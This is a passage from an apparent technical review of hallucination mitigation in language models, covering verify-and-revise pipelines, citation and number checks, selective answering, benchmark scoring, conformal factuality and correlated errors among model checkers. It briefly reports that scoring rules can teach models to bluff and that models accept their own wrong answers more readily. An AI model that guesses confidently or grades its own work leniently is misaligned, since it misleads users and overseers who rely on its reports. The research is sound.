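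The Stanford doctors could notice omissions because they were treating the patients. A doctor who meets a patient for the first time lacks this advantage, so the argument is strongest for summaries that one doctor passes to another.

The evidence that search will be the main cause is weaker. Some of the facts missing at Stanford came from events after the draft or from data stored outside the notes, and the model had failed to recognise others as important. Some tools also have a fixed limit on how much they can read. An earlier Epic tool, described in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, was limited to 8,192 tokens of input and output combined. In the Zanzibar assistant, a better embedding model made the retrieved passages more relevant but left the share of key facts in the answers almost unchanged, because the small language model was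 the limiting factor.

Roberts and colleagues say they know of no large study of how omissions affect clinical tools. An operator can still measure omissions on a sample by having experts read the full record, list the facts a good summary needs, and count how many appear. This takes more work than checking the claims in a summary, but checking only those claims would miss the omissions.

### Why a citation does not prove support

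Citations help readers find the source, but a model can cite a real passage for a claim that the passage does not support. Do Rosario and colleagues found that, among questions whose answers were in the collection, 98% of the wrong answers from CustomGPT.ai's product had citations. A rule that flags only answers without citations would have missed nearly all of these errors.

In law, an accurate quotation may still not support the claim it is cited for. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that an authority must support the claim in the relevant jurisdiction, on the relevant date and at the relevant stage of a case. A judgment that a higher court has since overturned would pass a check that the case exists and the quotation matches.

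Citations make checking faster, since a reader can go straight to one page instead of searching a whole collection. But they reduce the remaining errors only if someone opens the source and compares it with the claim, and Roberts and colleagues note that readers seldom do.

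## How much does checking and rewriting each claim remove?

A *verify-and-revise* system automatically checks each claim in an answer against documents and rewrites the claims that fail. In the most thoroughly audited test of this method, the checker probably caught about four in ten false claims, and rewriting fully repaired about two thirds of those.

### How verify-and-revise works

The method grew out of research on scoring long answers. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) split biographies written by language models into single facts and compared each with Wikipedia. Scoring whole sentences would have been too coarse, because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. SAFE, published in 2024, extended the approach to other long answers and used a search engine to find evidence.

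Both tools only score an answer. A verify-and-revise system also changes it:

1. A model writes an answer.
2. A model splits the answer into claims.
3. A search finds passages related to each claim.
4. A *verifier*, usually a model judge, labels each claim as supported, refuted or unverifiable.
5. A model rewrites the refuted claims.
6. The system splits and checks the new answer, and repeats the process until the verifier refutes nothing or the system reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

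The search matters because a model that reviews its own answer without new evidence relies on the same memory that produced the error. According to the survey *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), the value of a revision depends on what information the second pass has that the first did not. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering through Atomic Fact Checking*, checked answers against medical guidelines in this way. They reported a hallucination detection rate of 50% and an overall improvement in answers of up to 40%.

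### What the verifier flagged in the cardiology study

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (November 2026) applied the same design to four European Society of Cardiology guidelines. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory. Of these, 100 described a patient and 60 asked for specific facts. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini split the answers into claims and compared each claim with five guideline passages. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the refuted claims, in up to three rounds. The researchers ran the system three times with each of four retrieval set-ups, producing 1,920 final answers.

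Most evaluations count every flag as a caught error. Here, the researchers examined all 606 claims that the verifier refuted on its first pass, and a physician confirmed the ones they labelled as real errors. Only 284 (47%) contradicted the guidelines. The verifier was wrong about another 235, which agreed with the guidelines. Of the rest, 50 were correct according to some other source, and 37 followed a different version of the guideline.

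The 284 flags came from 59 distinct errors, many of which the verifier flagged in several runs or setups. About two thirds of the 59 were either wrong numerical thresholds or recommendations stated too strongly or too weakly. Only six were citations of a guideline for something it does not contain.

The four set-ups differed in how they divided and searched the guidelines. The first kept each record, such as a full table of recommendations, whole. The second split most tables into single recommendations or rows. The other two also used these smaller passages, but one searched only the relevant guideline and the other searched only the relevant section of it. In the table, recall is the share of the 59 distinct errors that the verifier flagged. Some recall figures are calculated from the reported counts.

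| Retrieval set-up | Flags | Real errors | Precision | Recall, one run | Recall, three runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Large passages | 141 | 63 | 44.7% | 35.6% | 71% |
| Small passages | 154 | 72 | 46.8% | 37.9% | 71% |
| Small, right guideline | 157 | 71 | 45.2% | 37.9% | 73% |
| Small, right guideline and section | 154 | 78 | 50.6% | 41.2% | 80% |

Smaller passages helped the verifier flag more real errors but also produced more false alarms, so precision barely changed. Adding the section filter gave the best result in every column, but with about 150 flags per set-up, chance could explain a six-point difference in precision. The filter also used the section from which the researchers had written each question, which a live system would have to identify itself.

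The set-ups caught partly different errors. When all four flagged the same claim, it was a real error 56% of the time, compared with 26% when only one did.

### Is it worth running the verifier three times?

Three runs together flagged about twice as many distinct errors as one run. Since each run costs less than two cents per answer, the researchers recommend three runs wherever recall matters.

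The figures do not show how much an operator would gain by checking one answer three times. Each run seems to have started with a newly written answer, so a run may have failed to flag an error because the model did not make it that time. The 59 errors also exclude any that the verifier never flagged, and counting those would lower recall in every column.

Combining runs also combines their false alarms. Across all runs and set-ups, the verifier flagged 160 distinct claims, of which 59 (37%) were real errors. The share is higher for individual flags (47%) because the verifier flagged each real error about five times on average and each of the other claims about three times.

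### How many errors did the verifier accept?

To estimate what the verifier missed, the physician reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts. Five were wrong. The sample included all 11 claims that a second model had disputed, and three of those were wrong, compared with two of the other 89. After correcting for this oversampling, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 6.7%.

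The verifier accepted 14,274 claims, so the estimate projects to about 452 missed errors (95 to 963). That is more than the 284 it caught. Together, the audit and the blind review give an approximate table of outcomes for the first pass:

| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 284 | 322 | 606 |
| Accepted | about 452 | about 13,822 | 14,274 |

The verifier's sensitivity was therefore about 39% (range roughly 23% to 75%), and its specificity was about 98%. About 5% of the claims were wrong before correction.

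The two rows define errors differently. In the audit, a claim counted as wrong only if it contradicted the guideline text, while in the blind review a physician judged whether it was clinically correct. Counting the 37 claims from other guideline versions as caught errors would raise sensitivity only to about 42%, so this difference matters less than the small sample. The estimate is based on five errors, two of which were the same mistake, a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170.

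The blind review also covered only claims the verifier had marked as supported. The system lets unverifiable claims through as well, including every statement it classifies as patient-specific. Nobody measured how many of these unverifiable claims were wrong.

### Did errors fall by an order of magnitude?

The system reduced the number of false claims from 284 to 49, or by about 83%. The researchers conclude that it reduces hallucinated content roughly tenfold, but they compare the 284 false claims with the 32 final answers that had genuine errors (1.7% of all answers), rather than with the 49 false claims in those answers.

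The 83% covers only errors that the verifier detected. An answer counts towards the 1.7% only if it still contains a claim that the verifier refutes, so errors that the verifier accepted are never counted. If the 452 missed errors stayed in the answers, the total number of errors fell from about 736 to about 501, a reduction of roughly a third. Across the blind review's range of estimates, the reduction could be from 19% to 62%.

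The share of faulty answers would also be much higher than 1.7%. If the missed errors were spread at random over the 1,920 answers, about 21% of answers would contain at least one, with a range of 5% to 39%.

### How a wrong refutation creates an error

Suppose an answer correctly gives the usual dose of a drug as 5 mg, but the search returns a passage about patients with kidney disease, who should take 2.5 mg. The verifier refutes the claim, and the rewriter changes the dose to 2.5 mg. When the verifier checks the new answer against the same passage, the dose matches, so the process stops and the system records a successful correction even though the answer is now wrong.

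In the cardiology study, the process ended with no refuted claims in 85% to 95% of cases. The verifier can stop refuting a claim either because the rewriter corrected it or because the rewriter made it so vague that no passage contradicts it. The table shows what happened to the 59 distinct real errors and to the 75 distinct correct claims that the verifier refuted by mistake.

| Result | Real errors | Correct claims refuted by mistake |
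|---|---:|---:|
| Correct at the end | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened but defensible | 8 | 17 |
| Rewriting introduced an error | 4 | 15 |
| Unchanged despite the refutation | 1 | 12 |
| Still refuted after the last round | 6 | 8 |
| Different results in different runs | 2 | 5 |

Rewriting repaired 64% of the flagged claims that were wrong and damaged 20% of those that were correct. The earlier calculation of residual error assumed 60% and 5%. At the measured rates, rewriting repairs more errors than it adds as long as at least 24% of flags are right, and in this study 47% were. But if only 1% of claims were wrong and the verifier's error rates stayed the same, about 15% of flags would be right, and rewriting would add more errors than it removed.

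Rewriting introduced 17 (35%) of the 49 genuine errors that the verifier still flagged in the final answers. These 17 are only about 3% of all remaining errors, including those the verifier missed. However, the 17 do not include errors that rewriting introduced and the verifier then accepted, like the dose in the example. The verifier also still refuted 27 claims that had been correct all along.

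Checking claims with a second model before rewriting them could prevent some of this damage. When GPT-5.4 judged the same 606 claims against the same passages, it also refuted 234 of the 284 real errors and 149 of the 322 other claims. Rewriting only the claims that both models refuted would raise precision from 47% to 61%, but would leave 50 of the 284 errors in place.

### Harm from correction in other tasks

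*BiVerify* (2026) compares three correction methods on the same 543 correct and 647 incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. Its own method repaired 40.3% of the wrong solutions and damaged 4.1% of the correct ones. An older method, ProgCo, repaired 9.4% and damaged 3.7%.

Both methods increased the number of correct solutions here. If only 100 of 1,000 solutions were wrong and the repair and damage rates stayed the same, BiVerify would repair about 40 solutions and damage 36, for a net gain of about 4. ProgCo would repair about 9 and damage 33, for a net loss of about 24.

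Repeated checking does not produce a stable label for every claim. In *VERGE* (2026), a system extracts symptoms from clinical notes, and a verifier sent 367 of its 4,033 claims back for refinement. The label stayed the same for 62% of these and changed for 22%. The other 16% kept switching labels until the five-round limit, and the system then referred them to a person, which is safer than accepting the last label.

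### Repairing answers based on retrieved documents

The cardiology system rewrote a claim only if a passage contradicted it. A system can instead act on every claim that its source does not support, which catches more errors but changes more correct text. In August 2026, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat tested this approach in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, using RAGTruth, where people had marked the unsupported passages.

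Their system first uses a fine-tuned Llama 2 model to flag faulty answers. The researchers trained this detector five times at each of two sizes, changing only the random seed, and one run failed at each size. They inspected 20 outputs from one of the failed models and all were empty, although its training loss had looked normal. An operator could mistake empty output for a sign that the detector had found no errors. Among the successful runs, the larger model had an average F1 score of 78.8% and the smaller one 74.8%, a gap that chance could explain.

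The repair experiment used the larger model's best run, which flagged 916 of 2,700 answers, including 740 of the 943 faulty ones. The other 203 faulty answers went to the user unchanged, so 7.5% of all answers would still be faulty even if every repair were perfect.

A second model then checked each claim in the flagged answers. Among the claims the researchers could match to human labels, the second model flagged 1,035 of 1,206 unsupported ones (86%) and 1,549 of 5,715 supported ones (27%), so 40% of its flags were right. If the faulty answers the first detector missed contain as many unsupported claims on average as the ones it caught, the two stages together find about 67% of unsupported claims.

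Mulakkayala and colleagues compared three ways of handling a flagged claim. In one example, an answer states that a woman was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison, but only the possible prison term appears in the source.

- **Deleting** the claim removes the sentence length as well as the unsupported date.
- **Replacing** it with text from the source gives "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison."
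- **Rewriting** it gives "She could face 15 years in prison."

If a replacement or rewrite failed a further check, the system tried a simpler option and, as a last resort, deleted the claim. Three models then judged whether each full answer still contained a hallucination. Some figures in the table are calculated from the reported differences.

| Repair | Text kept | Judged faulty by Qwen | By Llama | By Gemma |
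|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Delete | 64.3% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Replace | 74.8% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewrite | 80.1% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

All three judges ranked the methods in the same order, with deletion leaving the fewest faulty answers and the least text. The judges' percentages are much less reliable than their ranking, because they also reported hallucinations in 74% to 98% of the answers that people had marked as clean.

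Deletion appears to work much better when measured by the human labels than by the judges' percentages. Deleting every flagged claim would cut the unsupported share of the matched claims from 17.4% to 3.9%. That would leave 171 known unsupported claims, so at most 19% of the 916 answers would contain one. The true share may be higher because the researchers could not match about an eighth of the claims to the labels.

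The system also made many unnecessary edits. It changed 83.5% of the clean answers that reached the repair stage, which is about 8% of all clean answers. Some edits lost the original meaning. In one restaurant description, the system replaced a claim about the "classy and casual" ambiance with a source sentence about an overwhelming menu. Nobody measured whether the repaired answers were still useful, and a system can score better on a measure that counts only hallucinations by deleting more text.

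### What can fixed rules settle?

A *deterministic check* applies fixed rules instead of relying on a model's judgement. It gives the same result every time, and an operator can see exactly why a claim failed. Such checks can conclusively identify some errors, but they do not interpret sources.

| Check | Error it can settle | Error it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a cited case or paper | The source does not exist | The source exists but does not support the claim |
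| Compare a quotation with the source | The wording differs | The quotation is accurate but misleading |
| Search the source for a number | The number appears nowhere | The number describes something else |
| Repeat a calculation | The arithmetic is wrong | The inputs are wrong |

#### Citations

*Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) describes a simple procedure for student dissertations. The reader looks up each reference in an index such as Crossref, then compares the authors, year and venue with the index's record. The lookup catches most entirely invented references.

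However, a failed lookup is weak evidence that a citation was invented. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be found. In November, İlter's *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrected the figure to 0.14%, or 13 fabricated references among 9,012. The original software had read the references from PDF files and often joined an identifier to the text after it, which made the lookup fail. None of the 939 citations it had labeled phantoms turned out to be fabricated.

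The improved software also missed most of the 13 real fabrications on its first pass. Only 5 of them were among the 49 candidates it produced. Most of the others had titles close to those of real works. Nine of the 13 combined parts of real publications, and two of these had the correct identifier of the work they distorted. One had the right identifier for the paper "Self-Refine" but invented authors and a longer title. An automatic comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine, and İlter found the rest by reading the entries.

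Gaps in a database cause false alarms too. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested models with search tools on excerpts from legal briefs. The test included 132 correct citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as hallucinated, while GPT-5 more often looked elsewhere and flagged 25%.

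In the same test, GPT-5 found 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misrepresented rulings but only 53% of wrong page numbers, because many page numbers are available only in commercial databases. Its precision was just 41%. A program with the full opinion could check the quotations by exact comparison, but deciding whether a ruling supports an argument requires reading it. Looking up a citation confirms only that the authority exists. According to *Commit or Abstain?*, the State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify both that cited authorities exist and that they are accurate.

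#### Numbers

A number can appear in the right document and still be the wrong answer. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) asked three models about company filings. One question was how many shares of Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which appears in a filing but is the holding of one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

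Between 95% and 99% of the models' numerical claims passed a check that compared only the digits and arithmetic with the cited source. Among the claims that failed at least one check, 68% to 82% passed this one but referred to the wrong company, period, unit or quantity. Some of these claims were correct calculations from the wrong inputs.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, found the same pattern in papers written by AI research agents. They labelled 256 numbers by hand and estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers exist somewhere in the agent's files but belong to another experiment, measure or run. One paper reported a multiplier of 1.57, but the only matching value was a timing of 1.57 seconds. A check that looked only for the value accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. A check on drug doses or clinical thresholds would have the same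 weakness if it searched a passage for the number without checking which patients it applies to.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a stricter check that still uses no model. It compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the same number in the files. It then repeats the comparison with ten slightly different numbers, such as 0.4573 in place of 0.4583, and certifies the original only if it matches better than all ten.

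This check certified 85 numbers, of which 78 (92%) were traceable to the right result. But it certified only about a quarter of all numbers, and most of the rest were traceable too. An operator can use it to reduce how many claims a person has to read, but deleting everything it does not certify would remove more correct numbers than wrong ones.

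## What does declining to answer achieve, and at what cost?

A system can decline to give a doubtful answer instead of repairing it. In *selective answering*, the system gives an answer only if its risk score, an estimate of how likely the answer is to be wrong, is below a threshold. Any detector that produces a score, such as semantic entropy, can supply this estimate. Unlike rewriting, declining cannot introduce a new error, but users lose some correct answers.

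### How many correct answers does each avoided error cost?

*Coverage* is the share of questions the system answers, and *risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. If the score is informative, lowering the threshold reduces both, because the system withholds the most doubtful answers first and many of these are wrong. As the threshold falls further, the system withholds more correct answers for each error it avoids.

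Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. If we sort the answers by risk score into five groups of 200, from most to least doubtful, the groups contain 110, 52, 24, 10 and 4 errors. The table shows what happens as the system withholds one group after another.

| Coverage | Correct answers given | Wrong answers given | Risk | Correct answers lost per error avoided in this step |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
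| 100% | 800 | 200 | 20.0% | – |
| 80% | 710 | 90 | 11.3% | 0.8 |
| 60% | 562 | 38 | 6.3% | 2.8 |
| 40% | 386 | 14 | 3.5% | 7.3 |
| 20% | 196 | 4 | 2.0% | 19.0 |

Withholding the fifth of answers that the score rates most doubtful removes more than half of the errors, and loses less than one correct answer per error removed. If the score were useless, withholding any share of the answers would lose four correct answers per error removed, and the error rate among the remaining answers would stay at 20%.

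The best threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If one wrong answer does as much harm as three correct answers do good, the operator should stop at 60% coverage, because declining more questions would lose 7.3 correct answers for each error avoided. This assumes that a declined question is worth nothing to the user. If a person or a stronger model can answer it instead, the operator can reasonably decline more often.

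The token-level probe described earlier lost about one correct answer for every four errors it avoided. That ratio was low partly because most of the model's answers were wrong without the probe.

### A trained model or a filter after it

A filter that withholds answers leaves the model unchanged. The operator can adjust its threshold at any time, and people can check how many of the withheld answers were correct. Training a model to say it doesn't know builds the decision into the model, which often declines before writing an answer. This saves computation, but the operator may have no threshold to adjust and no withheld answer to check.

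Training can also damage the model's ability to answer. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to decide whether to solve a problem or pass it to a stronger system. To find out which problems a model could solve, they had it try each one five times. They then compared several ways of teaching it to predict the result.

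Models trained simply to output the right decision kept on average only 34% of their original performance on mathematics and 20% on science. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded a model for a right decision and penalised it for a wrong one, preserved about 100% on both. It also produced better decisions in most cases. For Qwen3-4B on mathematics, it raised the F1 score, averaged over the two possible decisions, from 0.51 to 0.80. Semantic entropy, which needed five full answers to each question, reached 0.75.

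A model can decline the right number of questions but still decline the wrong ones. After training on explanations from a stronger model, Qwen3-4B chose to attempt 82.4% of the mathematics problems and could solve 81.8%, but only 79.0% of its decisions to attempt or decline were right. Attempting every problem would have been slightly better, with 81.8% of decisions right. With reinforcement learning, 87.8% of its decisions were right.

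These scores do not measure the error rate a user would see. A mathematics problem counted as solvable if one of the five attempts succeeded, so a model could be scored as right to attempt a problem that it usually gets wrong.

An operator can combine both approaches but has to measure the filter again on the trained model. The remaining errors are in answers the model gave instead of declining, and Kim and colleagues found that these can be harder to detect.

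### Does scoring teach models to guess?

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing scores higher on average than declining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that scoring answers this way in training and evaluation teaches models to bluff. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers, similarly states that most benchmarks reinforce overconfidence during the later stages of training.

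Suppose a wrong answer instead costs c points. An answer with probability q of being right then earns q − c(1 − q) on average, which is positive only if:

q > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, a model should answer if it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of three points the threshold is 75%, and with nine it is 90%. The rule works only if the model estimates its chance of being right reasonably accurately, so a penalty doesn't protect against errors the model is confident about.

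Yang and colleagues showed that a different reward can teach a model to recognise its limits, although they rewarded a separate decision and did not change how answers are scored. Some benchmarks have changed their scoring. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, now offers a multiple-choice version of Humanity's Last Exam with an option to decline, and its version of a legal benchmark gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination.

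Models have also become more willing to decline. On an earlier version of the AA-Omniscience test, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 54% of questions correctly and about 40% wrongly. In September 2026, Gemini 4 Argon answered 50% correctly and 7.5% wrongly, according to figures in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). That is about one fewer correct answer for every eight fewer wrong ones. But the two models differ in more than their willingness to decline, and the comparison does not show that new scoring rules caused the change.

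### What AA-Omniscience measures

The current test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, has 3,000 questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software. Models answer without search or other tools. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer counts as zero.

The test's *hallucination rate* has an unusual definition:

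wrong / (wrong + partly correct + declined)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among questions the model did not answer correctly. It is usually much higher than the share of all questions answered wrongly. The table combines the leaderboard with figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The shares of wrong answers, Claude Fable 5.2's hallucination rate, and Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy are calculated from the published scores.

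| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of answers given | Net score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 57% | 13% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 4–5% | 11% | 7% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 50% | 21% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 4% | 4% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.2 has both the highest net score and the highest hallucination rate in the table. It answers all but a few questions correctly, and it gives wrong answers to more than half of those few.

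Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 54% and a rate of 88%, which means it gave wrong answers to 88% of the 46% of questions it did not answer correctly. This gives the 40% above. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports both figures but incorrectly describes the rate as wrong answers divided by all answers. Under that definition, the correct and wrong shares would add up to 142%, when they can't exceed 100%.

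A model that declines every question has a hallucination rate of zero, so a low rate does not make a model useful. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard lists MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate on the earlier version of the test, at 1%.

The hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. If Claude Fable 5.2 correctly answered another 1% of the questions, all of which it had previously declined, its wrong answers would stay at 12% but its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, its overall index gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. The improvement would therefore slightly lower the model's index score.

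In the net score, one wrong answer cancels one correct answer, which may not suit an operator. If each wrong answer subtracted three points, Claude Fable 5.2 and the two Gemini models would all score between about 42 and 46, and Claude Opus 5.5 would score about 13. An operator can repeat this calculation with a penalty that suits its own product. The error rates will differ in a product that uses retrieval.

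When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, the best model had a net score of 4.8 and only three scored above zero. The best score is now 67, even though the new version lowered most models' scores by removing questions that had become too easy.

### How conformal factuality chooses a threshold

Selective answering can discard a long answer because of one doubtful claim. *Conformal factuality* deletes only the doubtful claims, and it sets the threshold so that a chosen share of answers should contain no false claim afterwards. Here a high score means that a claim is well supported. For n calibration answers and an error level α, such as 10%, the method works as follows:

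1. The operator collects questions like those the system will receive and has the model answer them. Software splits the answers into claims and scores each claim, and people or a trusted model label the claims true or false.
2. For each answer, the operator finds the lowest threshold that leaves no false claim above it. This is the score of the highest-scoring false claim. If the answer has no false claims, it is the lowest possible threshold.
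3. The operator sorts these thresholds from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 answers and a 10% error level, this is the 90th.
4. In each new answer, the system deletes every claim that scores at or below that threshold.

Suppose an answer has claims with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and only the third is false. The answer's threshold is 0.80, which removes the false claim but also the true claim scored 0.60.

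The method works because, if a new answer comes from the same source as the 99 calibration answers, its threshold is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions in the combined order. The operator doesn't know that threshold, but it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th calibration threshold, in which case the system deletes every false claim. With 99 answers, the strictest possible error level is 1%. A lower level would require a position beyond the end of the list, so the system would have to delete everything.

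### What the guarantee covers

After filtering, a new answer has at least a 1 − α probability of containing no false claim. This guarantee applies to whole answers, and an empty answer counts as a success.

The guaranteed probability is an average over all questions and over the random choice of calibration answers. Suppose 90% of questions are routine and the rest are harder. After filtering, 96% of answers to the routine questions are free of false claims, but only 36% of answers to the harder ones are. The overall share is the guaranteed 90%, yet almost two thirds of the answers to the harder questions contain a false claim. The true share also varies with the calibration sample. With 99 calibration answers, it will usually be between about 83% and 95% for a particular threshold.

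The method also assumes the labels are correct. If the labeller overlooks a certain kind of error, the threshold will let similar errors through, and the guarantee will cover only errors the labeller would have recognised.

Filtering claims to meet a strict target can remove much of an answer's content. The table covers answers with 20 claims, of which 5% are false on average. It assumes that errors are independent and that the scores have an AUC of 0.90, with equal spreads for true and false claims. Without a filter, 36% of these answers would contain no false claim.

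| Target share of answers with no false claim | False claims the filter must delete | True claims it also deletes |
|---|---:|---:|
| 80% | 78% | 15% |
| 90% | 89% | 29% |
| 95% | 95% | 43% |
| 99% | 99% | 70% |

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found the same pattern in tests on biographies, mathematics problems and search questions. At high factuality targets, every scoring method kept only a limited share of true claims, and some answers ended up empty, even though the model always received reference material meant to be sufficient for an answer. Small entailment models scored claims about as well as much larger language models, so a larger scorer may not solve the problem.

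### When new answers differ from the calibration answers

The guarantee no longer holds if the live answers differ systematically from the calibration answers. Suppose the operator in the example above chose the 90% target and then moved the system to a subject where 15% of claims are false instead of 5%. Even if the scores separated true claims from false ones equally well, only about 73% of answers would be free of false claims. If the AUC also fell to 0.80 because false claims scored higher while the scores of true claims stayed the same, the share would be about 45%.

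Chen and colleagues tested a different change, in which they calibrated thresholds on claims from GPT-4 and applied them to answers from small open models. For Qwen3-4B, the share of answers without false claims could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was large on mathematics. Some entailment scorers still met the target, but they deleted many more true claims, and their advantage did not carry over consistently to other models.

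In another test, plausible false claims replaced some of the true ones. When the test answers contained more false claims than the calibration answers, the share of clean answers dropped sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration answers brought that share back to the target but left many more answers empty. The scores did not separate the new false claims from true ones well enough, so removing them required deleting most of the text.

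Changing a model's settings can alter the scores enough to break the calibration, even when the questions come from the same source. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) found this in tests of eight small models on four datasets at different sampling temperatures and levels of *quantization*, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. An operator therefore needs new calibration answers after changing these settings, just as after changing the model or subject.

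### A limit on false alarms instead

A related method limits how many correct answers a system withholds. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, combined several uncertainty scores, including semantic entropy. Their calibration set contains only questions that the model answers correctly. For each score, the detector calculates a *p-value*, which is roughly the share of calibration questions that look at least as suspicious as the new one:

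p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (1 + n)

The detector then sorts the p-values and compares each with its own limit. With four scores and a target of at most 10% false alarms, the limits are about 1.2%, 2.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%, ignoring a small safety margin. The detector flags the question if one score is extremely unusual or several are moderately unusual. Li and colleagues report that this method was more consistent than any single score across four model families and two question sets.

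With a large enough calibration set, the false alarm rate is very likely to stay below the target. This limits how often the system declines questions it would have answered correctly, but it doesn't guarantee that the detector catches many errors. All the scores in the study measure disagreement between repeated answers, so an error that the model repeats every time can look normal on all of them. The labels are also rough. A question counted as correctly answered if at least 18 of 20 sampled answers shared enough wording with the reference, and an answer with one wrong date could pass.

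## Do second detectors and human reviewers catch what the first one missed?

A second check helps only when it catches errors the first one missed. The correlation in the earlier formula for joint misses measures how much their misses overlap. Language models share many of their mistakes, even when different companies built them. Fixed rules and people tend to miss different errors than models do, so they can catch more of what a model missed. But people seem to correct fewer of a model's mistakes when they see its suggestions before answering.

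### How often do models make the same mistake?

When models answered multiple-choice questions about Colombian law wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

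*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial overlap in errors across hundreds of models, with greater overlap between more accurate models. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

The overlap also depends on the kind of error. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined code that models wrote in the programming language Rust. Of the invented modules (software components), 55% appeared in more than one model's code, compared with 25% of the other hallucinations.

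Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted such overlap into a number of independent votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number is:

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

Kohli had nine judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise that number above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, and on two other datasets the best member beat the panel. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli included many sentences on which people disagree, so some of these shared errors may be defensible readings.

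Correlations between pairs of models can also make a large panel look safer than it is. Voting can't produce a correct answer when every model gets the question wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that pairwise correlations underestimated the share of open-ended questions that every model got wrong by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3.

### Does a checker from another model family help?

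Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs of models drawn from 15 open models in five families. Both models in each pair judged the same claims, and probes read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

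The gain is small because two checkers that each miss many errors will miss some of the same ones by chance. If each accepts 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both will accept 8.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 reduces this to 7.2%, while keeping it at 0.3 and lowering each checker's miss rate to 15% reduces it to 6.1%. The share that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs and datasets, so an operator learns more from testing the specific pair than from knowing which companies made the models.

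Using a model to check its own answers is still a poor choice. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), which used questions about medical images, every model accepted its own wrong answers more readily than wrong answers from other models. The comparison accounted for how lenient each model was in general.

### Combining different kinds of evidence

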